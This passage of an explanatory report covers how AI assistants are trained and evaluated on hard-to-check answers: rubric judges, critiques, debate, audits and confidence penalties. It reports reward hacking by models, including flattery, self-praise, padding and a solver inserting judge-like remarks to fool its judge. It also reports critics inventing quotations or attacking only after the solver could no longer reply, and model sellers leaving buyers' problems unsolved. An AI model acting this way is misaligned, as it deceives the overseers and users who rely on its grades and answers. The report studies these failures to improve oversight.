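The two figures differ because training selects for grading mistakes. It makes any answer that earns credit more likely, whether or not the credit is deserved, so mistakes that are uncommon when judging ordinary answers can make up most of the apparent progress. With the stronger judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of the new medical credits, with no upward trend. The weak judge's pattern also appeared when the researchers trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

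The judges made much the same kinds of mistakes in every run. They credited an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted something on the right topic that did not make the required point. The first mistake is easy to make with one criterion in the bicarbonate rubric, which requires the calculation of 780 units "before noting the adjusted dose for safety". A careless judge would give those points to an answer that stopped at 780. Splitting the criterion in two should help, although the stronger judge also made these kinds of mistakes, but less often.

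*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some cruder exploits: flattery, padding and self-praise, as when a model states that its own answer is accurate. It also presents a testbed in which researchers add a known bias to a judge and observe how a model learns to exploit it.

Gaming tends to get worse as training continues. With the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training score kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall and proposed leaving out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. When Motwani and colleagues tried a version of this on fiction, it improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on another.

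Stopping training in time is a simpler defence, but a team needs a way to judge when to stop. It can use scores from a panel of strong judges, but these are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

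### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge can't apply criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

The trained model's answers were more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were worse on factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91), and they contained more incorrect claims. The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether the answer was correct or avoided a fault. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every false or distracting thing it might add.

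This evidence is limited because every judge was a language model, the researchers ran each training set-up only once, and they didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. Still, AI judges are known to favour long answers, so that bias would not explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones.

The finding also makes the HealthBench gains reported elsewhere weaker evidence of better answers. About three-quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards answers for including particular content. Under the stronger judge, the model's HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training, even though the panel preferred the model's answers from before training. A model can therefore score higher on this kind of test while giving worse answers. To check for this, a team should periodically ask experts to compare answers from before and after training without showing them the rubric.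 If the experts prefer the old answers, they can usually say what is wrong with the new ones, and the team can add that to the rubric.

### When the expert is wrong

Training on experts' judgement can produce answers better than the experts would have written, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Motwani and colleagues found that even a small model can pick out stories better than those it typically writes. But experts can reward only what they recognise as good, so an answer that is right for a reason the expert doesn't know will lose points.

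This is already happening in some fields. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and the model's answer was right in each case.

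The researchers had graded carefully, and had asked for numerical answers to avoid relying on an AI judge. But as a model improves, a larger share of its apparent errors are really errors in the answer key. If an expert's key is wrong 8% of the time and the model is wrong 2% of the time, independently, about four-fifths of their disagreements are the expert's mistakes. Most of the answers that a team penalised by training on that key would therefore be correct. A second expert should review the disagreements before they enter the training data, and should see the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

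Similar mistakes could remain in a legal rubric for years, because a lawyer who disagrees with a model's answer about an untested clause can't settle the question by redoing a calculation, as physicists can.

AI judges are not a safe substitute for expert raters, because models still fall short of expert standards in some kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the group holds models to the standards it expects of people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks, met the standard for an employee.

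AI judges also tend to favour text like their own. A judge with this bias would reward a model for writing the way models already do and might miss improvements, as did the AI judge that often failed to choose repaired answers. Before trusting a judge, a team should compare its grades with experts' grades on a set of answers that includes some excellent ones written by people.

### Cost and coverage

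Rubrics are expensive to set up, whereas user ratings cost almost nothing and cover everything people ask, in every language. If a physician earns $150 an hour and needs half an hour to write and check the criteria for one question, 5,000 questions cost $375,000. A judge model can then use the same rubrics to grade any number of answers, including those of later models, and the only added cost is running the judge, though the rubrics need revising when the law or the medical evidence changes.

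Most questions will never have their own rubric. General criteria can cover these questions, but their quality varies. Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic list, with items such as "response is concise", worked worse than criteria written for each question. Motwani and colleagues got good results on HealthBench with just 13 general criteria, but they had drawn them from HealthBench's own rubrics. A team could do the same in tax or law by having experts write detailed rubrics for a few hundred questions and then picking out the criteria that recur.

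User reactions can help experts choose which answers to review. A thumbs-down tends to be more informative than a thumbs-up, so answers with a thumbs-down are a sensible place to look for criteria missing from the rubric. Experts also need to review a random sample, because users won't give a thumbs-down to the most convincing mistakes.

Expert rubrics suit credence tasks in which a qualified person can judge the answer by reading it and other qualified people would mostly agree.

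| Credence task | Who can judge it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two drugs interact | A pharmacist | The user may not mention a relevant illness |
| A tax question | A tax adviser | Rules change every year and differ between countries |
| A contract clause | A lawyer in the right jurisdiction | Courts have not settled every point |
| Security of a script | A security engineer | The fault may depend on the rest of the system |
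| A translation | Someone fluent in both languages | Such people are scarce for some pairs of languages |
| A summary of an unread report | Someone who has read the report | Each report needs its own criteria |

The AI judge also needs the full report to grade the summary, for the same reason that the reward model in the reading experiment needed the text.

The method is less useful for advice on business decisions, because an expert can check whether the advice considers the main risks but not whether the decision will turn out well. It also cannot settle questions of value, such as who was right in the quarrel with the sister. Problems at the edge of human knowledge may not be search tasks for anyone, so some researchers are trying to make answers easier to judge, for example through debate and critique.

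## Helping a non-expert judge an answer

Lawyers can't read every answer about a lease, so developers also try to make answers easier for non-experts to check. By the earlier rule, a user checks an answer only if the check costs less than the expected loss from a mistake (c < pL). Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant has misread a clause, and would lose $500 if it has. The expected loss is $25. Finding the relevant law would take two hours, which the tenant values at $40, so they don't look. If the answer quotes the relevant paragraph and links to it, checking takes three minutes and costs about $1. For this tenant, the credence task has become a search task, and their rating is more useful as training data.

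The same quotation may also make the tenant less suspicious, because legal text looks authoritative. A tenant who now puts the chance of a mistake at 0.1% expects to lose only 50 cents, and so skips even the three-minute check. Any method of this kind can make people surer of wrong answers, so a team should compare the false approval rate with and without it.

### Citations and highlighting

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to compare pairs of cars and choose the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a tool built on GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool took about half as long and rated the experience at 4.4 out of 5, against 3.1 for the search engine. For one car in the last comparison, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space, using the figure with the seats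 up instead of folded down. In that comparison, 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. Yet the two groups rated their results as about equally reliable, so most of those who chose wrongly because of the tool had evidently not noticed the error.

Citations help a non-expert judge an answer only if the reader opens them, and many readers don't. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) summarises earlier research in which a citation raised trust even when the source was irrelevant. About a quarter of ChatGPT's citations failed to support the answer, and people who checked such a source trusted the answer much less. An unopened citation can therefore only raise the false approval rate. In the paper's own pilot study, six participants opened the source 30% of the time, and 70% of the time when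 the answer began with an admission of doubt. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier finding that hedges make people follow fewer wrong answers.

Showing the evidence next to the answer saves the reader a click. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of AI answers to everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Some answers were true, some contained a small falsehood (for example, that swallowed gum can often block the intestines) and some were absurd. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three search results, and a third searched for themselves.

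| Answer | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Small falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Large falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

The figures are average accuracy ratings out of 5. Search results made people more sceptical of false answers but not of true ones. The effect was modest, and people still rated small falsehoods above the middle of the scale. The test was also fairly easy, since about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer.

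Both groups with search results rated the assistant itself lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55. A company that chose features by user ratings might remove the search results that helped people catch mistakes, just as it might remove hedges.

A second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, with 120 people, tested coloured highlighting. The tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On a comparison where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting and 53% with red highlighting. When the tool also marked the more probable measurements in green, 58% chose correctly. Most of the improvement came from people who saw a measurement marked in red and asked again.

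However, the researchers had set up the experiment so that the warnings would be accurate. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query in the hard comparison, so its mistakes had low probabilities and a second query usually corrected them. The experiment shows that many people will act on an accurate warning. But a model that has learned a widespread mistake may give it a high probability, and the tool would colour it green.

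### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can give a rater its sources, its reasoning or its conclusion, and these have different effects. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The researchers also built an AI checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

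But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least sure, a majority vote among several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. The researchers therefore kept the checker's verdicts where it was confident and sent the rest to people, with one of ten forms of help. People relied too much on the checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Seeing only search results and quotations improved their accuracy where the checker was right and didn't lower it where the checker was wrong. Combining the verdicts of people who had this help with the checker's confident verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

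As the raters gained practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made the raters worse at judging answers. A team that adopts this method should repeat the comparison periodically with its current raters.

Explanations don't always mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that pointed out relevant passages and how each one bore on the verdict. People who read them followed wrong advice no more often than people who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that staying close to the evidence makes flaws easier to spot, but they warn that an assistant could persuade people by quoting selectively.

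Evidence is less useful when a layperson can't interpret it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right most of the time (in fact 75%), and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their final answers were right 73–74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, but it made no significant difference overall.

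The research did raise their confidence in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. For a question like the tenant's, this worrying result matters more than the encouraging ones on swallowed gum. The researchers worded the questions so that a search would not find the answer directly, and a search often won't directly answer a question about a lease clause either. The tenant may find the right paragraph of the law and still misjudge how it applies.

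### Critiques

Before a rater judges an answer, a model can write a critique listing possible errors, which gives the rater something narrower to check than the whole answer. If an assistant tells a tenant in England that a deposit of eight weeks' rent is lawful, the critique might be that the law caps most deposits at five weeks' rent. The tenant can look up this one claim without understanding the rest of tenancy law.

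*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the early experiments. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics also invented flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write better critiques but also produce answers that are harder to criticise, so better critiques don't guarantee that raters will keep up. Jain and colleagues add that McAleese's critic did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

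Invented flaws make a critic's objections less informative. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by four. If the critic instead objects to 60% of right answers, an objection multiplies those odds by only 1.3, and a rater who believes every objection will reject most of the right answers.

Elasky and colleagues measured how adding a critic affects approval, with language models as judges. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was right. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its solution unopposed. Adding a critic cut the judge's approval of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as it did without the critic. The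 other two pairs showed no benefit.

In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less on its own once a critic had spoken, and treated the objection as testimony instead of a claim to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and gives a different condition, that the judge must be above some threshold of capability. Before a team gives critiques to its raters, it can easily test both possibilities by comparing the critic's accuracy with the raters' own and seeing whether raters check the objections. The team probably doesn't need a long exchange, because the critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit.

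### Debate before human judges

In debate, two models defend different answers and a judge chooses between the answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who is assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. This imitates an assistant that is trained to win approval and has no opponent.

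In early studies, whether debate helped judges depended on what they could see. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. A larger study that year by Zachary Kenton's group gave debaters and judges the same information, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Recchia and colleagues report from those studies that judges agreed more often with a stronger single adviser, whether it was right or wrong, and so became less accurate. They also report that when the adviser could choose its own side, adding an opponent improved judgements where the adviser was wrong and worsened them where it was right.

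Two newer studies tested people who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, and made sure about half started with a false belief about the topic.

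| Subject | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for right and wrong advisers. People ended up agreeing with the adviser in about 84% of sessions when it was right (r) and 63% when it was wrong (w), so their approval multiplied the odds that the adviser was right by only about 1.3. In a debate, they chose the true side 70.1% of the time, so their choice multiplied the odds that the chosen side was right by about 2.3. This is a real improvement, though they still chose the false side 29.9% of the time.

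People with mainstream views who began and ended with the wrong answer also gained about twice as much confidence with the single adviser as with a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges' confidence after a debate helped indicate whether they were right. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A team could therefore train only on the confident judgements, though this would mean discarding many others.

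The result for debate alone in the second experiment is weaker than it looks. The judges' accuracy rose 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the starting figure was worse than guessing. The researchers balanced true and false beliefs in much the same way for the single adviser's judges, who started at 51.3%, so the low start may have been partly bad luck and some of the improvement may be a return to normal. Judging from the percentages, about 90 people took part in this condition, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points and may be no better than guessing. The weighted vote of several judges did better. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

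In both experiments, one debater was also guaranteed to be defending the correct answer. A tenant has no such guarantee, since two models may agree on a wrong reading of a clause or defend different wrong readings.

Debates also take time. The COVID-19 sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which is reasonable for a paid rater but not for a user deciding whether to sign a lease. For training, the judge would usually have to be another model, and Carro and colleagues found that this doesn't always work. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been due to chance.

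### Debate as a way of training

Debate may be more useful during training than as a tool for raters, because the critic can adapt as the assistant learns new ways to impress the judge. In an early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training models to win debates made their judge 4 points more accurate, while training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

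Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a stronger model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If v is the share of verdicts that accept the solution, the rewards are

solver: v

critic: 1 − v

so the critic gains exactly what the solver loses. One model plays both parts, with different instructions. The correct answers played no part in the rewards, but the researchers used them to measure what training did.

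Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks as if it were the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but the stability matters more on a credence task, where nobody can tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

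Training did not make the critic honest. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques until the judge accepted almost all of them, and the researchers had to limit each critique to 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. In another experiment, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solutions kept improving.

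In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the DeepMind work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest. That seems reasonable if the answers do improve. But a critic trained this way would be a poor choice for helping users, who would have to deal with its bluffs.

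Without a way to measure accuracy, a team may not notice that its training needs a correction such as the word limit. The researchers saw accuracy collapse without the limit, but a team training on lease questions would have no such measurement and might see only that the judge had become harder to satisfy. The researchers say they don't know whether the benefit carries over from mathematics to tasks without checkable answers.

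### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

A developer can also train the assistant to write answers that are easier to check, instead of adding a critic. In the best-known attempt, described by Elasky and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used several rounds of an adversarial game to train a large model to write solutions that a small model could evaluate. The method rewards clear reasoning, which Elasky and colleagues point out is different from rewarding true conclusions.

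Showing the working lets a user check the steps of an answer, but it may not reveal a missing condition. Suppose someone in the US asks how much they can deduct for a home office, and the assistant replies "$900". The user can't check this from the reply alone. If the assistant adds that the office measures 180 square feet and that the simplified method allows $5 per square foot, the user can check the measurement and the multiplication, and quickly look up the rate. But employees generally can't claim this deduction on their federal tax return, and an employee could follow every step without noticing that the assistant never asked whether they were self-employed. The working makes the arithmetic a search quality, but the missing condition is still a credence quality, and the clear steps may even make the answer more convincing.

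Layout alone doesn't seem to help. Kenton and colleagues also tried making the solver set out its work in numbered steps of limited length, with no critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that the formatting took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics, but they did not test this. A weak judge may also accept a tidy series of steps too readily.

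### Agreement between answers

Some methods check a model's answers against each other instead of using a human judge. If an assistant says that a lease clause is void but, when the question is reworded, says that the landlord can enforce it, at least one of the answers is wrong. A more ambitious method, unsupervised elicitation, takes many related claims and searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the model. It then trains the model on those labels.

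When repeated runs of an AI checker disagree, that is a good reason to send the answer to a person, but agreement is not a good reason to trust it. Jain and colleagues ran their checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and treated the share of runs that gave it as the checker's confidence. The 280 difficult sentences were those on which 62% of the runs or fewer agreed. Based on the reported accuracies, the checker was right about 92% of the time on the other sentences, but they still contained more than half of its mistakes (about 125 of roughly 236). By the earlier rule for evidence, high agreement multiplied the odds that a verdict was right by about 1.7, and low agreement multiplied them by about 0.2.

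People can use the same technique in conversation. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 participants questioned a model about law, medicine and Lojban. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one. In 40 of these, the participant did so by drawing out contradictions, by combining the model's answers to questions asked in different ways, or both. The researchers doubt that this will work against a model that has consistent mistaken beliefs or is good at deceiving people.

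A model can make consistent mistakes without deception. If most of what it learned about tenancy law came from before a reform, its answers about deposits, notice periods and evictions may agree with each other but all be out of date. Nothing in the model would contradict them, so cross-checking them wouldn't help. Training on mutually consistent labels could even increase the model's confidence in the outdated answers.

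### Questions with no answer key

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, even when the judges did not. They needed those answers to measure accuracy and, in most of the debates, to decide which debater would defend the truth. Developers most want help with questions that have no answer key, and there is little evidence about those.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with an AI critique of a conference paper. The paper's original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from the same AI critique scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. They may have agreed more closely because the critique settled some points, or because they all took their opinion from it. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what score the paper deserved. A team that measured only agreement between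 raters would count the result as progress in either case.

Judging a critique of an answer may be more practical than judging the answer itself. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) collects arguments on questions that have no agreed solution, with critiques that the researchers rated by hand. Rating a short critique took them 5 to 15 minutes. Critiques written by models were weak disproportionately often, which is a reason for caution about showing them to raters on this kind of question. The ratings are partly subjective, and although the researchers could not see who had written a critique, they could often guess.

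A team could also use questions that have no answer yet, such as appeals awaiting a court's decision. An assistant would predict and explain each outcome, and laypeople would approve or reject the predictions, some with the help of a debate or critique and some without. Because nobody would know the answers yet, nobody could assign a debater to the true side or adjust the rules to fit the answers. After the court ruled, the team could count how many wrong predictions each group had approved.

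## Audits, penalties and rewards for calibrated confidence

Customers can't accurately review a car repair or a legal opinion, but other arrangements protect them to some extent. The law may hold a seller responsible for a bad result (liability). A customer may see what the seller did, as when a mechanic hands over the old part (verifiability). One firm may diagnose the problem and another fix it, so the first gains nothing by finding an expensive fault. An independent body may certify good sellers. All four have counterparts in training an assistant, and the evidence favours liability.

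### Liability and visible work

Dulleck and colleagues also tested liability and verifiability in the experiment where they found that reputation had little effect. Each buyer had either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and didn't know which. The seller knew, and chose between two treatments. One cost 2 points and solved only small problems, and the other cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

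Under liability, the rules prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. Under verifiability, sellers had to charge for the treatment they had given, but they could still give the wrong one. The table covers markets in which buyers could not recognise sellers or choose between them. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Treated big problems left unsolved | Efficiency |
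|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Ruled out | 84% |
| Both | 82% | Ruled out | 81% |

Standard theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough. With verifiability, a seller could price the two treatments at 6 and 10 points, earn the same profit on both, and so have no reason to give the wrong one. But sellers set prices like these only about 4% of the time. Most chose prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable. Verifiability did more when buyers could choose between sellers, with efficiency at 34% instead of 13%. Liability brought it to 92%.

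The experiment tested perfect liability, which no court can provide. Dulleck and colleagues point out that patients can't easily prove they are still in pain, and that results often also depend on what the customer does. Buyers also paid higher prices under liability.

An assistant that shows its sources offers something like verifiability. The user can see which web pages it consulted, but not whether they were the right ones. Liability corresponds to penalizing the assistant for a wrong answer, however good the answer looked.

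The experiment didn't test separating diagnosis from treatment, and the field evidence that Dulleck and colleagues cite is mixed. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, the profit on each drug influenced what they prescribed. But a study of heart disease found that combining diagnosis and treatment raised costs but sometimes improved patients' health. In training, separation would mean that the people who judge whether answers are right aren't responsible for the assistant's popularity. An AI judge built from the same model as the assistant is not really separate, because it will probably make the same mistakes.

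### Language models as sellers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version of this market in which people bought from other people or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model by Anthropic. Erlei instructed the model to maximise its own payoff. Efficiency here is income as a share of the highest possible income, including what people earned by staying out of the market, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2011.

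| Rule | Human sellers | Model as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61% | 37% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% |

Without liability, the model gave every buyer the cheap treatment, while most human sellers were honest. Liability made the model as efficient as the human sellers, but it still charged more and left buyers with less of the gain.

In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective. With neither liability nor verifiability, efficiency was 74% when buyers could see the chosen objective and 52% when they couldn't. Many buyers moved to sellers who had told the model to maximise the two sides' total payoff. Buyers could trust this disclosure because the experimenter controlled it, but someone using a commercial assistant can't check what its training rewarded.

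Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers. In one-round markets, every buyer entered when sellers were liable. Over 16 rounds without liability, prices fell and most buyers still entered, but sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff left essentially all big problems unsolved, even when they had a reputation because buyers could recognise them from earlier rounds. The buyers responded to low prices and gave little weight to whether a seller had a reason to cheat. Sellers with no stated objective did only a little better, with reputation reducing the share of big problems they left unsolved from almost 100% to 87%. In the matching human markets of 2011, the share was 73% without reputation and 64% with it.

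Instructions to care about fairness or the total payoff cut the share to 6% or less. Sellers who maximised the total payoff usually lost money, so no real firm could run them for long. A developer has more control over a model's objective than a market has over a mechanic's. But these sellers always received a correct diagnosis, so they only had to act on it honestly. An assistant may not have the right answer, so its training must also give it a reason to admit this.

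### When users don't understand a true certificate

Zhang and colleagues explain how certification can fail even if every certificate is true. Their argument is a theoretical model with no data. Two AI companies each choose between a fast, cheap system and a reliable one that is slower and costs more to build and run. A company with a reliable system can buy a truthful certificate, but only a fraction λ of users understand it. The average user therefore sees the reliable system's advantage as

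λv − ℓ

where v is the value of making fewer errors and ℓ is the cost of waiting longer for answers. Suppose v is 10 and ℓ is 3. The reliable system is really better by 7 for everyone who uses it, but if only 20% of users understand the certificate, it seems worse by 1. A company can spend more on certification to raise λ, but this may not pay. Both companies may then offer the unreliable system, even though society would be better off if one of them offered the reliable one. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

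Their assumption about users is plausible, since participants in the experiment on markets for AI systems described earlier made limited use of quality scores even when they could see them.

In the model, liability works whether or not users understand anything, because it makes unreliable answers more expensive to supply. A minimum standard doesn't depend on users' understanding either, but it would ban fast, cheap tools that are good enough for brainstorming. Heavy liability might lead companies to make their assistants refuse too many questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing liability for companies that pass an audit.

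A team that publishes its assistant's accuracy shouldn't expect this to change how users rate individual answers, so it needs to include the results of its accuracy checks in the training score.

### A penalty for confident errors

Suppose experts audit a random share q of an assistant's answers and subtract L points from every confident answer they find to be wrong. A thumbs-up is worth 1 point, and users approve right, wrong and hedged answers at the rates r, w and h, as before. A confident answer that has a chance p of being right then earns an average of

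p × r + (1 − p) × (w − qL)

and a hedged answer earns h. Bluffing stops paying when

qL > w − (h − pr) / (1 − p)

For example, if p = 0.5, r = 0.9, w = 0.8 and h = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.8 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.5. The penalty must then be above 0.5 if experts audit every answer, and above 10 if they audit 5% of answers.

This discourages only answers that are no more likely to be right than wrong. With the same approval rates, a higher standard requires a much larger penalty.

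| Confident answers should pay only above | Average penalty, qL | L with 5% audited | L with 20% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of being right | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 58 | 14.5 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 118 | 29.5 |

### The noise from rare, large penalties

A mechanic who hears that inspectors visit one garage in twenty may become more careful before any inspector arrives, but a model in training learns only from the scores it receives, and rare penalties make those scores vary widely. If 5% of answers are audited and the penalty for a wrong one is 10, the average penalty per wrong answer is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Auditing 1% of answers with a penalty of 50 gives the same average but raises the standard deviation to about 5.

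To estimate the average loss to within 0.1, the team would need about 1,800 wrong answers in the first case and 9,500 in the second. Experts would audit 90 to 95 of them in either case. For the same precision, cutting the audit rate therefore saves no expert time and slows training.

Training methods that compare several answers to the same question can also reinforce wrong answers that experts didn't check. Suppose the assistant writes eight answers, all confident and all wrong. With a 5% audit, there is about a one-in-three chance that experts will check at least one. If they check exactly one, that answer loses 10 points and lowers the group's average. The other seven then score above average, so training makes them more likely.

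It is better to audit whole questions than individual answers. An expert establishes the right answer to a question once, and an AI judge compares every attempt with it. This also takes less expert time. In the medical training run described earlier, with 20,000 questions and 16 answers to each, auditing 5% of the answers at ten minutes apiece would take about 2,700 hours. Establishing the right answer to 5% of the questions at the same pace would take about 170 hours.

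Even then, some common algorithms rescale the scores within each group so that their spread is the same. A penalty of 10 then has little more effect than a penalty of 1, and the unaudited 95% of questions, where bluffing still raises the score, can outweigh the audited 5%. The team can turn off the rescaling. Alternatively, it can train a model on the audited answers to predict any answer's chance of failing an audit, then subtract a small penalty from every score in proportion to that chance. This penalty removes most of the noise, but the assistant may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, so experts have to keep auditing new answers.

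### Penalties matched to a confidence target

When someone can mark every answer, the score doesn't need user approval at all. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and subtracting

t / (1 − t)

for a wrong one, where t is the confidence the developer wants before the assistant commits itself. An answer with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, which is a slip) and 9 for 90%.

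Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise a model's score. Some exams for people already subtract marks for wrong answers, and candidates know the rule before they start. Kalai and colleagues likewise want each question to state how confident a model should be before answering. One model could then do best at every confidence target. For example, it might answer a question when the target is 50% but decline the same question when the target is 90%. A developer could check for this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at several targets. The paper proposes a change to tests and reports no training experiment.

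The method depends on reliable marking. At a target of 95%, a wrong answer loses 19 points. If experts mistakenly mark 5% of right answers as wrong, even an answer that is certain to be right scores zero on average, because it gains 0.95 points and loses 0.95. The assistant would learn that answering never raises its average score. A team should therefore set the target below the accuracy of its own marking.

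Lenient marking does the opposite. Suppose the target is 90%, but the markers approve 80% of wrong answers, like the users in the audit example. A wrong answer then scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, on average, so answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even though the instructions set the threshold at 90%.

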